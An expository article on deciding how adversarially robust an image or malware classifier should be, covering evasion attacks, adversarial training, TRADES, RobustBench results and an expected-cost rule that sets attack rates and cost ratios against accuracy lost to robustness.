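# Choosing how robust to make a classifier by weighing attack likelihood against natural errors

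## Clean accuracy, robustness and the point chosen between them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as files into malware and harmless software. Adversarial robustness is its ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Engineers mostly build classifiers by training neural networks on large sets of labelled examples, and judge them by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs they classify correctly. The share of unaltered inputs they get wrong is the natural error, written e. Training that makes a network harder to fool usually raises e, so an organisation that deploys a classifier has to decide how much accuracy to give up for robustness. That decision depends on how often attackers appear, how much harm their successful attacks do and how much harm the extra natural errors do.

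### Evasion attacks and the perturbation budget

An evasion attack is a deliberate change to an input, made at the time of use, so that the model gets it wrong. The best-known example is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which used the image classifier GoogLeNet. A faint pattern added to a photograph shifted each pixel value by .007 on the network's internal scale, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (described in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

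The pattern is cheap to compute. Let x be the image, y its true label, θ the network's parameters and J the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient of J with respect to x gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that makes the answer worse. The attacker keeps only the sign of that gradient and takes one step of size ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Such small changes matter because they add up. If every input to a linear unit moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output rises by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average magnitude of the weights. An image has thousands of pixel values, so the total change can be large even though no single pixel has visibly changed.

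The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the model should withstand, and its meaning depends on how change is measured. The attack on GoogLeNet used the max norm (ℓ∞), which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, so it allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest stay the same. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually test at 8/255 in ℓ∞ (eight brightness steps out of 255) or at 0.5 in ℓ2. Neither limit covers rotations or deformations, which a person would also ignore. ε describes only the size of an attack, and a separate quantity, the attack rate p, describes how often attacks occur.

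### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The obvious remedy is to train on attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues did so with their one-step attack, and one network's error on attacked handwritten digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The form that became standard is due to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the task as a single optimisation problem with a minimum outside and a maximum inside:

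minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here L is the loss, E is the average over the data and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance every δ whose ℓ∞ norm is at most ε. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change to each image that raises the network's loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding parameters that keep the average loss low even under those changes. Training alternates between the two problems.

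1. Take a batch of labelled images and shift each one at random within its budget.
2. Move every pixel a short way in the direction that raises the loss, pull back any pixel that has left the budget, and repeat. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD. On CIFAR-10 the procedure used seven moves of two brightness steps each, inside a budget of eight.
3. Keep the original labels, and adjust θ to lower the loss on these altered images.
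4. Go on to the next batch, where the attack starts afresh against the updated network.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good experimental evidence, though not proof, that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. The one-step attack is a poor substitute because networks trained on it at large ε overfitted to its narrow range of examples and had no resistance to PGD.

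Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from the start. A wide network that reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training reached 87.3% after adversarial training at 8/255. It classified 45.8% of attacked images correctly when the attacker had access to the network itself. Accuracy was 64.2% when the attacker prepared the images on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when that copy had ordinary training. The adversarial error a, which is the share of attacked inputs that the model misclassifies, therefore depends on what the attacker knows as well as on the model. Robust accuracy is 1 − a, and benchmarks normally report it for the best-informed attacker.

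### TRADES and the boundary error

Adversarial training in this form offers one dial, ε. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added another with a method that they named TRADES. It starts from an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

If the model already misclassifies an input, an attacker with budget ε doesn't need to change it, and the input counts towards the natural error. If the model classifies the input correctly, the attacker succeeds only when the input lies within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes, because an allowed change can then move it across. These inputs make up the boundary error. No input counts towards both errors, so the sum is exact, and a can never be smaller than e against a worst-case attacker.

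Gradient methods cannot minimise counts of mistakes directly, so TRADES puts a smooth loss in place of each term:

minimise over f: E[ L(f(X), Y) + β · max over X′ of L(f(X), f(X′)) ]

where X′ ranges over the inputs within ε of X. The left-hand term penalises wrong answers on unaltered inputs. The right-hand term compares the network's output at X with its output nearby and does not involve the true label Y, so it penalises instability and nothing else. The weight β is the regularization strength (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ). With β near zero one gets ordinary training. With β very large the best solution is a network that gives the same answer everywhere, perfectly stable and useless.

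Zhang and colleagues trained one architecture on CIFAR-10 at ten values of β. Raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6%. Each point of clean accuracy lost gained much less robust accuracy at the top of that range than at the bottom. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raised robust accuracy by 11.2, while going from 4 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.4.

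A larger ε also lowers clean accuracy. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 had clean accuracies of 89.0%, 85.7% and 79.8%, respectively. Clean accuracy can also fall without any gain in robustness. The same architecture, trained at 8/255 on the plain one-step attack, had 84.9% clean accuracy and classified no attacked images correctly. Choosing the two settings requires knowing how harmful each kind of error is as well as how often it occurs.

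### Why robustness costs accuracy, and how much it must

Part of the reason is that robust training has to separate boxes of half-width ε around the data points, not just the points themselves. This takes a more complicated boundary, and a bigger network to represent it. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong attack ended up predicting one class for everything, although they learned the task well with ordinary training. Where boxes from different classes overlap, no boundary can separate them. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme case, in which the inputs are points on a line and the true label flips every ε. A classifier that always gives the true label has natural error 0 and robust error 1, while one that always answers "positive" has 1/2 for both.

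The trade-off is rarely this severe on real tasks, and on easy ones it nearly disappears. On handwritten digits, the TRADES sweep raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% while clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a percentage point. When Goodfellow and colleagues added attacked images to the training, the natural error on digits even fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

As Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) point out in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, the earlier impossibility results, by Tsipras and by Nakkiran, concern linear classifiers, which can draw only flat boundaries. Those results leave open whether a more flexible classifier must lose much accuracy to become robust. The paper studies two-class problems in which the classifier may be any region of space. The Bayes classifier, which is the best on unaltered inputs, gives each point its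 likelier label. Adversarial training at budget ε produces a different region, and the paper's theorem limits how far either region can extend beyond the other. The distance is at most a constant times √ε when the Bayes boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε when it is smooth.

This is a bound on distance, which they call geometric accuracy, and it is not a bound on the error rate. It is still encouraging about the error rate, since the inputs that fall between two nearby boundaries are ones on which both labels are almost equally likely, and even the Bayes classifier gets close to half of those wrong. (The flipping labels above are no counterexample. The constant belongs to a fixed set of data, and that example redraws the data for every ε.)

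The theorem is less applicable in practice. Its constant depends on the data and typically grows with d, the number of input values. The version for finite data requires between ε^(−3d/2) and ε^(−3d) samples, depending on the smoothness of the boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so at ε = 8/255 even the smaller number has nearly seven thousand digits, while the training set has 50,000 images. Much of the clean accuracy lost for robustness in practice may plausibly be due to too little data and too small a network. If so, more data and a larger network should reduce the loss.

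### The frontier in 2026

Results on CIFAR-10 fit that reading. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard where every model is tested with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. They lower a model's listed robust accuracy when someone finds a stronger attack. As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It is a very large network trained with 300 million synthetic images. The network of Mądry and colleagues is listed at 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, so both accuracies have risen together. On CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes, the top model had 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

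Higher robust accuracy figures exist, but they need careful interpretation. Another model on the CIFAR-10 list scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack better suited to its design. *DIGN* (November 2026) reported 75.68% under AutoAttack and 82.09% clean accuracy for a defence that relies on noise. Croce and colleagues exclude defences that behave randomly when used, because these often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

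The clean figures can also understate the accuracy lost to robustness. The loss looks like a single point because the ordinary network on the same leaderboard, at 94.78%, is a modest one trained without the synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's models with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related architecture and found an average loss of 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.47 on CIFAR-100. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% clean accuracy, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

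Anyone choosing among such models can rule some out without knowing anything about attackers. If one model makes fewer mistakes than another on both unaltered and attacked inputs, there is no reason to choose the other. The remaining models form the accuracy-robustness frontier, where choosing a model with fewer mistakes on one kind of input means accepting more on the other.

| CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench | Natural error e | Adversarial error a | On the frontier? |
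|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive smoothing (ensemble) | 4.77% | 31.94% | yes |
| MixedNUTS (ensemble) | 4.81% | 30.29% | yes |
| Large network, 300 million synthetic images | 6.32% | 26.29% | yes |
| Ordinary network | 5.22% | 100% | no |
| Mądry and colleagues | 12.86% | 55.96% | no |
| TRADES | 15.08% | 46.92% | no |

The ordinary network is off the frontier only because its natural error is high for a network of its kind. An ordinary model with a natural error of 0.5% belongs on the frontier too, at the end where nearly every attack presumably succeeds, and it is the right choice for a system that nobody attacks.

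The operating point is the model and settings that an organisation actually deploys, described by their e and a. Moving it from MixedNUTS to the large network means 151 more mistakes in every 10,000 unaltered images and 400 fewer in every 10,000 attacked ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the attack rate and on how serious each kind of mistake is. Leaderboards include neither. Where a failure could do serious harm, regulators, customers or the organisation's own management may want to see the reasons for the choice. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure in a stated context. For a classifier that faces attackers, part of that argument has to justify why the organisation chose that operating point from the frontier.

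## The expected-cost rule and the break-even attack rate

An organisation needs a common unit to compare mistakes on ordinary inputs with mistakes under attack. It can set the cost of one natural error to 1 and the cost of one adversarial error to k, the cost ratio. If one successful fraud costs a bank as much as ten ordinary misclassifications, k is 10.

### Deriving the rule

Attackers alter a fraction p of the inputs, and the model gets a share a of those wrong. Of the remaining inputs it gets a share e wrong. The expected cost per input is therefore

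(1 − p)·e + p·k·a

Suppose the organisation considers replacing a standard model with a more robust one, which adds Δe to the natural error and takes Δa off the adversarial error. The change costs (1 − p)·Δe on unaltered inputs and saves p·k·Δa on attacked ones. It pays when the saving is larger than the cost:

p / (1 − p) > Δe / (k·Δa)

The left-hand side is the odds that an input comes from an attacker. Solving for p gives the break-even attack rate, at which the two models cost the same:

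p* = Δe / (Δe + k·Δa)

Below p* the standard model is cheaper, and above it the robust one is.

RobustBench lists two networks with the same architecture. The ordinary one has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while an adversarially trained one from 2023 has 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy, so Δe is 2.34 points and Δa is 67.31 points. If attackers have altered 100 images out of 10,000, the robust network makes about 232 more mistakes on the 9,900 ordinary images and 67 fewer on the attacked ones. If both kinds of error have equal costs, the ordinary network is the better choice, because the 1% attack rate is below the p* of 3.4%. If an adversarial error costs ten times as much as a natural one, the 67 avoided errors are equivalent to about 673 natural errors, and the robust network has a much lower expected cost.

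For this pair, the choice depends only on the product of the cost ratio, k, and the odds of attack, p/(1 − p). The more robust classifier has the lower expected cost when k·p/(1 − p) exceeds Δe/Δa, which is 0.035. Uncertainty of a factor of ten in k therefore matters as much as the same uncertainty in the odds.

Δa has to reflect the attacks the classifier actually faces, but benchmark attacks all stay within a fixed perturbation budget. If half of the real attackers make larger changes that defeat both networks, the robust network helps against only the other half, so Δa falls to 33.7 points and p* nearly doubles, to 6.5%.

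### Earlier versions of the rule

The formula is older than adversarial training. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, applied it to software that monitors a computer network and raises an alarm when a session looks like a break-in. In their version, e is the share of harmless sessions that set off an alarm, a is the share of break-ins that the software misses, and p is the share of sessions that are break-ins. Their example was a detector with five sensitivity settings, and they assumed a missed break-in costs 500 times as much as a false alarm.

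Moving from the least sensitive setting to the next one raised false alarms from 0.002% to 0.005% of harmless sessions and detection from 60% to 66% of break-ins. The break-even rate for that step is one break-in per million sessions. A test that simulated a day's traffic at a US Air Force base had 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions, or about 65 per million, and at that rate the most sensitive setting had the lowest expected cost. The detector was useless outside a certain range of attack rates. Below about 0.07 break-ins per million sessions, ignoring every alarm had a lower expected cost than using the detector, and when break-ins exceeded 0.71% of sessions, so did treating every session as a break-in.

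Ulvila and Gaffney objected to ranking detectors by summary scores that leave out p and the cost ratio, and their objection applies equally to ranking classifiers by robust accuracy. Bunzel, by contrast, worries that any weighted average of clean and robust accuracy hides information, and so reports the two side by side. This is sensible for a benchmark, which has no deployment on which to base the weights. But an organisation choosing a model has to weight the two errors somehow, and using p and k at least lets others see and dispute the weights.

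For evasion attacks, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, derived the same threshold with k fixed at 1. They put it at about 17% for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, and thought that the share of inputs an attacker can influence might realistically be as low as 1%. They also allowed for a difference in running costs. If each prediction by the robust model costs D more, in units of one natural error, break-even (with k put back in) moves up to

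p* = (Δe + D) / (Δe + k·Δa)

D is close to zero for two networks of the same architecture, but it can be large for defences that classify each input many times with random noise added and combine the answers.

Samsinger and colleagues then compared an undefended network with four networks trained using different versions of a faster form of adversarial training. The undefended network was best when attackers altered less than about 10% of inputs, one of the four trained networks was best between 10% and 30%, and another was best above 30%. The other two were not best at any attack rate.

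Even a model on the accuracy-robustness frontier may never have the lowest expected cost. The adaptive smoothing ensemble is on the frontier, with a natural error of 4.77% and an error under attack of 31.94%. Suppose the alternatives are MixedNUTS (4.81% and 30.29%) and an ordinary model with a natural error of 0.5% that every attack defeats. With k at 1, MixedNUTS has a lower expected cost than adaptive smoothing when p is above 2.4%, and the ordinary model does when p is below 5.9%. These ranges overlap, so at least one alternative is better than adaptive smoothing at every p. Changing k shifts both thresholds together, and the ranges still overlap.

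### The model of Raff, Benaroch and Farris

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) use a simpler version of the rule to argue that most companies should not build robust models. They first posted the argument in 2023, and the version published at the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society has the same cost model.

The standard model has accuracy A and the robust model has accuracy A − z, so z is the accuracy lost. The calculation uses two assumptions instead of measured adversarial error. The first is that every attack on the standard model succeeds, so its adversarial error is 1. The second is that attacks on the robust model cause no additional errors, so its error rate is 1 − A + z on both attacked and ordinary inputs. This is the lowest adversarial error it could have against a worst-case attacker.

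Write c_n for the cost of a natural error and c_a for the cost of an adversarial one. The two models cost the same when

c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z)

Collecting terms leaves

c_n(1 − p)·z = c_a·p·(A − z)

This is the general rule with Δe = z and Δa = A − z. When the two costs are equal they cancel, the term p·z drops out of both sides, and

z = A·p

An attack does damage only if the standard model would otherwise have classified the input correctly. Attacks on such inputs make up a fraction A·p of all predictions, so it is not worth giving up more accuracy than that to stop them. In the paper's example, the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of predictions are attacks, so A·p is 0.95 percentage points and the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate.

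Robust training also costs more. Let D now be that extra cost per prediction, in money. If an error of either kind costs c, the robust model saves c·(A·p − z) per prediction, and it breaks even when

c = D / (A·p − z)

If the robust model in the example is 94.5% accurate, z is half a percentage point and A·p − z is 0.0045, so an error has to cost at least 222 times D for the robust model to break even. Raff and colleagues estimate that training an ordinary model costs between $40 and $100,000, and that training a robust one takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. If ordinary training costs $1,000, robust training costs $100,000, and the model makes 100 million predictions before it is retrained, D is about a tenth of a cent and the break-even error cost is 22 cents. With only a million predictions, the break-even error cost is $22.

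The multiple of 100 looks high for Mądry and colleagues' procedure, which computes eight gradients per batch where ordinary training computes one. But larger networks and hundreds of millions of synthetic images also require more computation.

When A·p is smaller than z, the formula gives a negative error cost, which is impossible. The robust model then makes more mistakes in total than the standard one, even counting attacks. It would be a worse choice even if the training were free, and its disadvantage grows as errors become more costly. When A·p equals z, the two models make the same number of mistakes, so the robust model has no savings from fewer errors to offset D.

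Two of the printed equations contain slips, in the proceedings as well as in the preprint. The general break-even equation has c_n where it needs c_n·z, and should read

p·c_a·z + c_n·z = p·(c_a·A + c_n·z)

The equation with training costs has a minus sign between the robust model's natural and adversarial errors, where a plus belongs:

c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p = D + (1 − A + z)·(c_n(1 − p) + c_a·p)

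Both of the paper's equal-cost results follow from the correct equations, so the slips don't affect the argument. Raff and colleagues also write that a robust model brings the greatest benefit when the standard model is least accurate, which is harder to defend. By their formula, the saving is A·p − z, which grows with A for a given z, because an attacker can spoil more correct answers when the standard model is more accurate.

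### Measured robustness and unequal costs

Both assumptions about attacks favour the robust model. In practice, a robust model misclassifies many attacked inputs that it would otherwise have got right, and an attacker with incomplete knowledge doesn't always fool a standard model. Replacing either assumption with a measurement should therefore raise p* and strengthen the case against robustness. Assuming equal costs, however, favours the standard model.

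The table gives p* for three robust models on RobustBench. The first column of rates uses the optimistic assumption of Raff and colleagues, and the other columns use measured robust accuracy. The ordinary model with 99.5% clean accuracy has no measured robust accuracy, so the last row is calculated as if every attack on it succeeds.

| Robust model, and the ordinary model it would replace | Accuracy lost | p*, optimistic, k = 1 | p*, measured, k = 1 | p*, measured, k = 10 | p*, measured, k = 1,000 |
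|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, replacing the leaderboard's ordinary network | 7.64 points | 8.1% | 14.8% | 1.7% | 0.017% |
| 2023 network, replacing the same ordinary network | 2.34 points | 2.5% | 3.4% | 0.35% | 0.0035% |
| Top model, replacing the same ordinary network | 1.10 points | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.15% | 0.0015% |
| Top model, replacing the best ordinary model (99.5%) | 5.82 points | 5.8% | 7.3% | 0.78% | 0.0079% |

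Replacing the optimistic assumption with measured robustness raises p* by a factor of 1.8 for the oldest network and by less than 1.4 for the newer ones, so the assumption seriously distorted results for the 2018 models but has only a modest effect now. Changing k matters more, since a tenfold increase lowers p* roughly tenfold. At k = 1,000, the 2023 network breaks even if attackers alter one image in 29,000.

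Unequal costs also change the paper's example. With 95% accuracy, 1% attacks and k = 10, the accuracy worth giving up rises from 0.95 points to 8.7, so a robust model with 86.3% accuracy would break even. At k = 1,000, a robust model that is right only 8.6% of the time would break even. An organisation in that position should ask whether to use a classifier for the task at all, as Ulvila and Gaffney's network operator stops relying on the detector once break-ins become common enough.

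The break-even rate also depends on how much attackers know about the model. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, against 100% for those with full knowledge. If the ordinary network misclassifies 33% of attacked images and the 2023 network misclassifies no more than its natural 7.56%, then Δa is 25.4 points, and p* is 8.4% at k = 1 and 0.91% at k = 10. Robustness is therefore worth considerably less against attackers with partial knowledge, but a cost ratio of ten more than makes up for the difference.

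The last two rows differ only in the model the organisation would otherwise deploy, yet p* differs fivefold. In Bunzel's figures for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, p* also depends heavily on this choice at a budget of 4/255. On unattacked images, the 30 robust models there were on average 8.52 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same architecture, and 17.88 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. Their average robust accuracy was 46.69%. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and k is 1, p* is 15% for the first comparison and 28% for the second. Matching the architecture isolates the effect of adversarial training, but an organisation deciding what to deploy should compare the robust model with the best one it could otherwise run, which may well have a different architecture.

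### Which organisations need a robust model

Raff and colleagues conclude from their model that most companies should not build a robust classifier. They concede that it is unrealistic to assume natural errors and successful attacks cost the same. If a bank's classifier wrongly approves a loan to an honest applicant, the applicant may repay it voluntarily or a court may order repayment, but a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that will not cooperate. They accept that the two costs may differ by orders of magnitude, and that a robust classifier may then be worthwhile.

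With that concession, the algebra alone no longer supports the recommendation, which now depends on attacks being rare. Raff and colleagues think that attackers with full knowledge of a model usually have easier ways to do harm. Someone who could secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's record. They put p near zero for evasion by such attackers, low for attackers who can only submit inputs and see the answers, and medium for those with partial knowledge. They base these levels on judgement, without measured rates. They also consider evasion by the two less informed groups a realistic threat, and a robust model an important defence against it. Their case for doing without a robust model therefore depends heavily on lowering p through controls outside the model, such as restricting who may use it.

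They exempt organisations that they expect to face persistent or especially damaging attacks. Governments are exempt because they face hostile states that have the resources to try many kinds of attack at once, and the exemption extends to governments' suppliers. Banks and other financial institutions are under continual attack because successful attacks pay so well. Commercially successful suppliers of models are exempt because an attacker who compromises one can reach all the customers who build on its models.

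Robustness is also warranted when attackers can buy a product and take it apart. For example, anyone could buy the Cylance antivirus program, extract strings of text from its list of trusted software and add them to malware, which the program then classified as harmless. Raff and colleagues regard robust training as one of the few workable remedies in such cases. They also advise other companies to include robustness in their long-term plans, since better security elsewhere will eventually make the model the easiest target.

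These categories are a reasonable first filter, but a company outside them can still have a high enough cost ratio to need a robust model. Suppose two companies each see one attack per thousand inputs and face the same trade-off as the 2023 network, where the robust model is worth using only if k·p/(1 − p) exceeds 0.035. For a photo-sorting service with k = 1, the value is about 0.001, so it should keep its standard model. For an online lender with k = 100, the value is about 0.1, so it should switch even if it isn't classed as a bank.

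## Turning the rule into a perturbation budget and a regularization strength

The lender and the photo-sorting service each chose between two finished networks. An organisation that trains its own classifier can make many more by changing the perturbation budget ε used in training and, if it uses TRADES, the weight β. The cost rule compares models whose errors have already been measured, so it cannot produce either number by itself, and in practice the organisation finds them by search.

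### From a grid of candidates to a choice

1. Decide which attacks the classifier has to resist, and how large they can be. Use the same attacks to test every candidate.
2. Train candidates over a grid of ε and β, including ordinary training (ε = 0), and repeat each with several random seeds.
3. Measure e and a for every candidate on the same held-out inputs.
4. Discard the candidates that are not cheapest at any attack rate.
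5. Compute p* between each remaining candidate and the next more robust one. These rates divide the range of p into intervals, each with one cheapest model.

We keep the test perturbation budget fixed, since it describes the attacker, and tune the training budget. The best model under the rule often has a training budget well below the test budget.

Step 4 is easiest to see on a graph with e on one axis and a on the other. For given p and k, all points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line, so a model above the line joining two others always costs more than at least one of those two. The adaptive smoothing ensemble is such a model.

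### A worked example with hand gestures

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise three gestures (idle, enable and disable) that switch a mobile robot between modes. They started with networks already trained on other pictures and adapted them using a set of 2,029 images. The attack could change each pixel by up to eight brightness steps out of 255. The table gives their averages over five seeds for ResNet-50, a mid-sized image network. The ranges of attack likelihood in which each network does best are calculated by treating errors with and without an attack as equally harmful.

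| Training budget ε (brightness steps) | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error e | Adversarial error a | Cheapest when k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.5% | 2.3% | 6.5% | 97.7% | p below 24.8% |
| 1 | 86.1% | 18.9% | 13.9% | 81.1% | never |
| 2 | 76.0% | 55.3% | 24.0% | 44.7% | p from 24.8% to 25.4% |
| 4 | 68.6% | 77.0% | 31.4% | 23.0% | p above 25.4% |
| 8 | 51.8% | 60.7% | 48.2% | 39.3% | never |

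The network trained at ε = 8 is never the best choice, because it makes more mistakes of both kinds than the one trained at ε = 4. The ε = 1 network is never the best choice either. It has a lower expected error than the ordinary network only when p is above 30.8%, but the ε = 2 network has a lower expected error than the ε = 1 network whenever p is above 21.7%. If an adversarial error counts ten times as much as a natural one, ordinary training stops being the best choice at a p of about 3.2% instead of 24.8%.

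A minimum standard of accuracy can change which network to use. Lechner and colleagues treat 80% test accuracy as acceptable for this task. Only the first two networks in the table reach it, so an operator who insists on that standard should use the ordinary network up to 30.8% and the ε = 1 network above that. This differs from minimising expected cost, because savings under attack cannot make up for accuracy below the standard.

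The decimals make the thresholds look much more exact than they are. ResNet-50's accuracies have standard deviations of 2 to 7 percentage points across seeds, and the ε = 2 network lies only half a point below the line joining its neighbours, so its narrow range could easily disappear in another run. The attack is also fairly weak, because it takes equal gradient steps from the unaltered image and doesn't try other starting points.

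The more serious problem is that the two accuracies come from different images. Robust accuracy was measured on about 200 validation images from the original collection, and test accuracy on 459 new images taken to resemble real use, which were evidently harder. On a single set of images, a could not be lower than e, yet the ε = 4 network has an a of 23.0% and an e of 31.4%. The mismatch therefore makes the more strongly trained network look better than it is. Raising only its a to 31.4% would extend the ε = 2 network's range from 25.4% to 35.7%.

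### Searching beyond ε

Lechner and colleagues tested six architectures at seven training settings each. Only two of the 42 combinations are ever the best choice under the rule. One is ViT-Small, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), with ordinary training. It reached 94.1% test accuracy and 0.8% robust accuracy. The other is the much larger ViT-Large, trained at ε = 8 with adversarial weight perturbation, which also disturbs the network's weights during training so that its outputs depend less on their exact values. It reached 88.9% test accuracy and 89.7% robust accuracy.

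Δe is 5.2 points and Δa is 88.9, so p* is 5.5% if both kinds of error are equally harmful and about 0.6% if k is 10. These are the lowest values that the two test accuracies allow, because the robust accuracy again exceeds the test accuracy. The accuracy gap also varies with the seed, and a change of one standard deviation either way would move p* from 5.5% to 1.6% or 9.1%. ViT-Large has 304 million parameters and ViT-Small has 22 million, so ViT-Large costs more to run, which would raise p* further.

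Changing the architecture and training method helped far more than adjusting ε on ResNet-50. The effect of each setting also depends on the others. Without weight perturbation, ViT-Large at ε = 8 had 47.2% test accuracy. With weight perturbation, the two larger ResNets at ε = 8 had about 42% test accuracy and 44% robust accuracy, almost exactly what a network would score by labeling every image "idle". An engineer who tuned one setting at a time on a ResNet would probably have discarded the combination that works best on ViT-Large.

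Lechner and colleagues conclude from this task and from driving and lidar experiments that adversarial training still loses more in accuracy than it gains in robustness. For the gesture task, the cost rule supports that conclusion only when attacks are rare and not especially harmful.

### How the test attack changes the choice

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) gives figures that avoid the problem of mismatched images. Hou and Liu trained ResNet-18, a smaller network, on CIFAR-10 at five budgets and tested each version with both PGD and the stronger AutoAttack. The table uses their results for attacks of 8/255 and assumes equal costs.

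| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Cheapest range of p, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Cheapest range of p, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 0.00% | below 8.9% | 0.00% | below 18.1% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 20.50% | 8.9% to 19.5% | 7.12% | never |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 28.68% | 19.5% to 24.8% | 17.95% | 18.1% to 22.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 36.57% | 24.8% to 40.5% | 26.78% | 22.7% to 49.6% |
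| 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% | above 40.5% | 31.29% | above 49.6% |

At an attack rate of 15%, PGD results favour training at 1/255, while AutoAttack results favour ordinary training. PGD overstates the robustness of the network trained at 1/255 almost threefold, so this network would be a sensible choice only if real attackers were no better than PGD. An organisation should therefore choose its test attack as carefully as it estimates p.

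The network trained at 8/255 is the most robust against 8/255 attacks. When tested with AutoAttack, it has the lowest expected harm only once about half of all inputs are attacked, if errors on attacked and natural inputs are equally harmful. If errors on attacked inputs are ten times as harmful (k = 10), that threshold falls to about 9%.

### The weight on boundary error, and why it is not β

Write b for the boundary error in the TRADES identity, so that a = e + b. The expected cost is then

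(1 − p)·e + p·k·(e + b) = [(1 − p) + p·k]·e + p·k·b

Dividing by the square bracket doesn't change which model is cheapest, and leaves

e + w·b, where w = p·k / ((1 − p) + p·k)

The weight w is 0 when there are no attackers, equals p when all errors do equal harm (k = 1), and approaches 1 as k grows. It never exceeds 1, because boundary errors occur only when there is an attacker, while natural errors occur either way. At an attack rate of 1%, w is 0.01 for k = 1, 0.09 for k = 10 and 0.50 for k = 100.

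Although w and β both multiply a boundary term, they are on different scales, so w can't be used as β. The weight w applies to counts of errors, while β applies to a smooth loss that measures how far the network's probabilities move. Zhang and colleagues swept β up to 5, a value that no attack rate or cost ratio could justify if β were the same as w.

Suppose there are two classes and the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. An attack that lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.55 to 0.45 changes the answer and gives a loss of 0.02. One that lowers it from 0.99 to 0.60 leaves the answer correct but gives a loss of 0.46. Only the first is a boundary error, yet training penalises the second about 23 times as heavily. No fixed conversion between w and β can correct this, because the relation depends on how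 confident the network is on each input.

The choice of β depends on how the measured errors change as β changes. In the sweep by Zhang and colleagues, raising β from 4 to 5 increased natural error by 1.2 points and reduced boundary error by 1.6 points, so the change is worthwhile only if w exceeds 0.75. That means an attack rate above 75% if errors are equally harmful with and without an attack, or above 2.9% if k = 100. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 is worthwhile once w exceeds 0.14.

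Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) show in *Playing it Safe* how misleading the nominal weight can be. They trained classifiers that could also decline to answer, and set out to minimise natural error plus λ times adversarial error, which is the cost rule with λ = p·k/(1 − p). In place of the adversarial count, they tried two smooth losses. At λ = 1, one loss produced 68.1% natural accuracy and 35.8% adversarial error, while the other produced 52.8% and 12.1%. With the first loss, the model trained at λ = 4 had the lowest sum of the two errors, 59.6 points, compared with 67.7 for the model trained at λ = 1.

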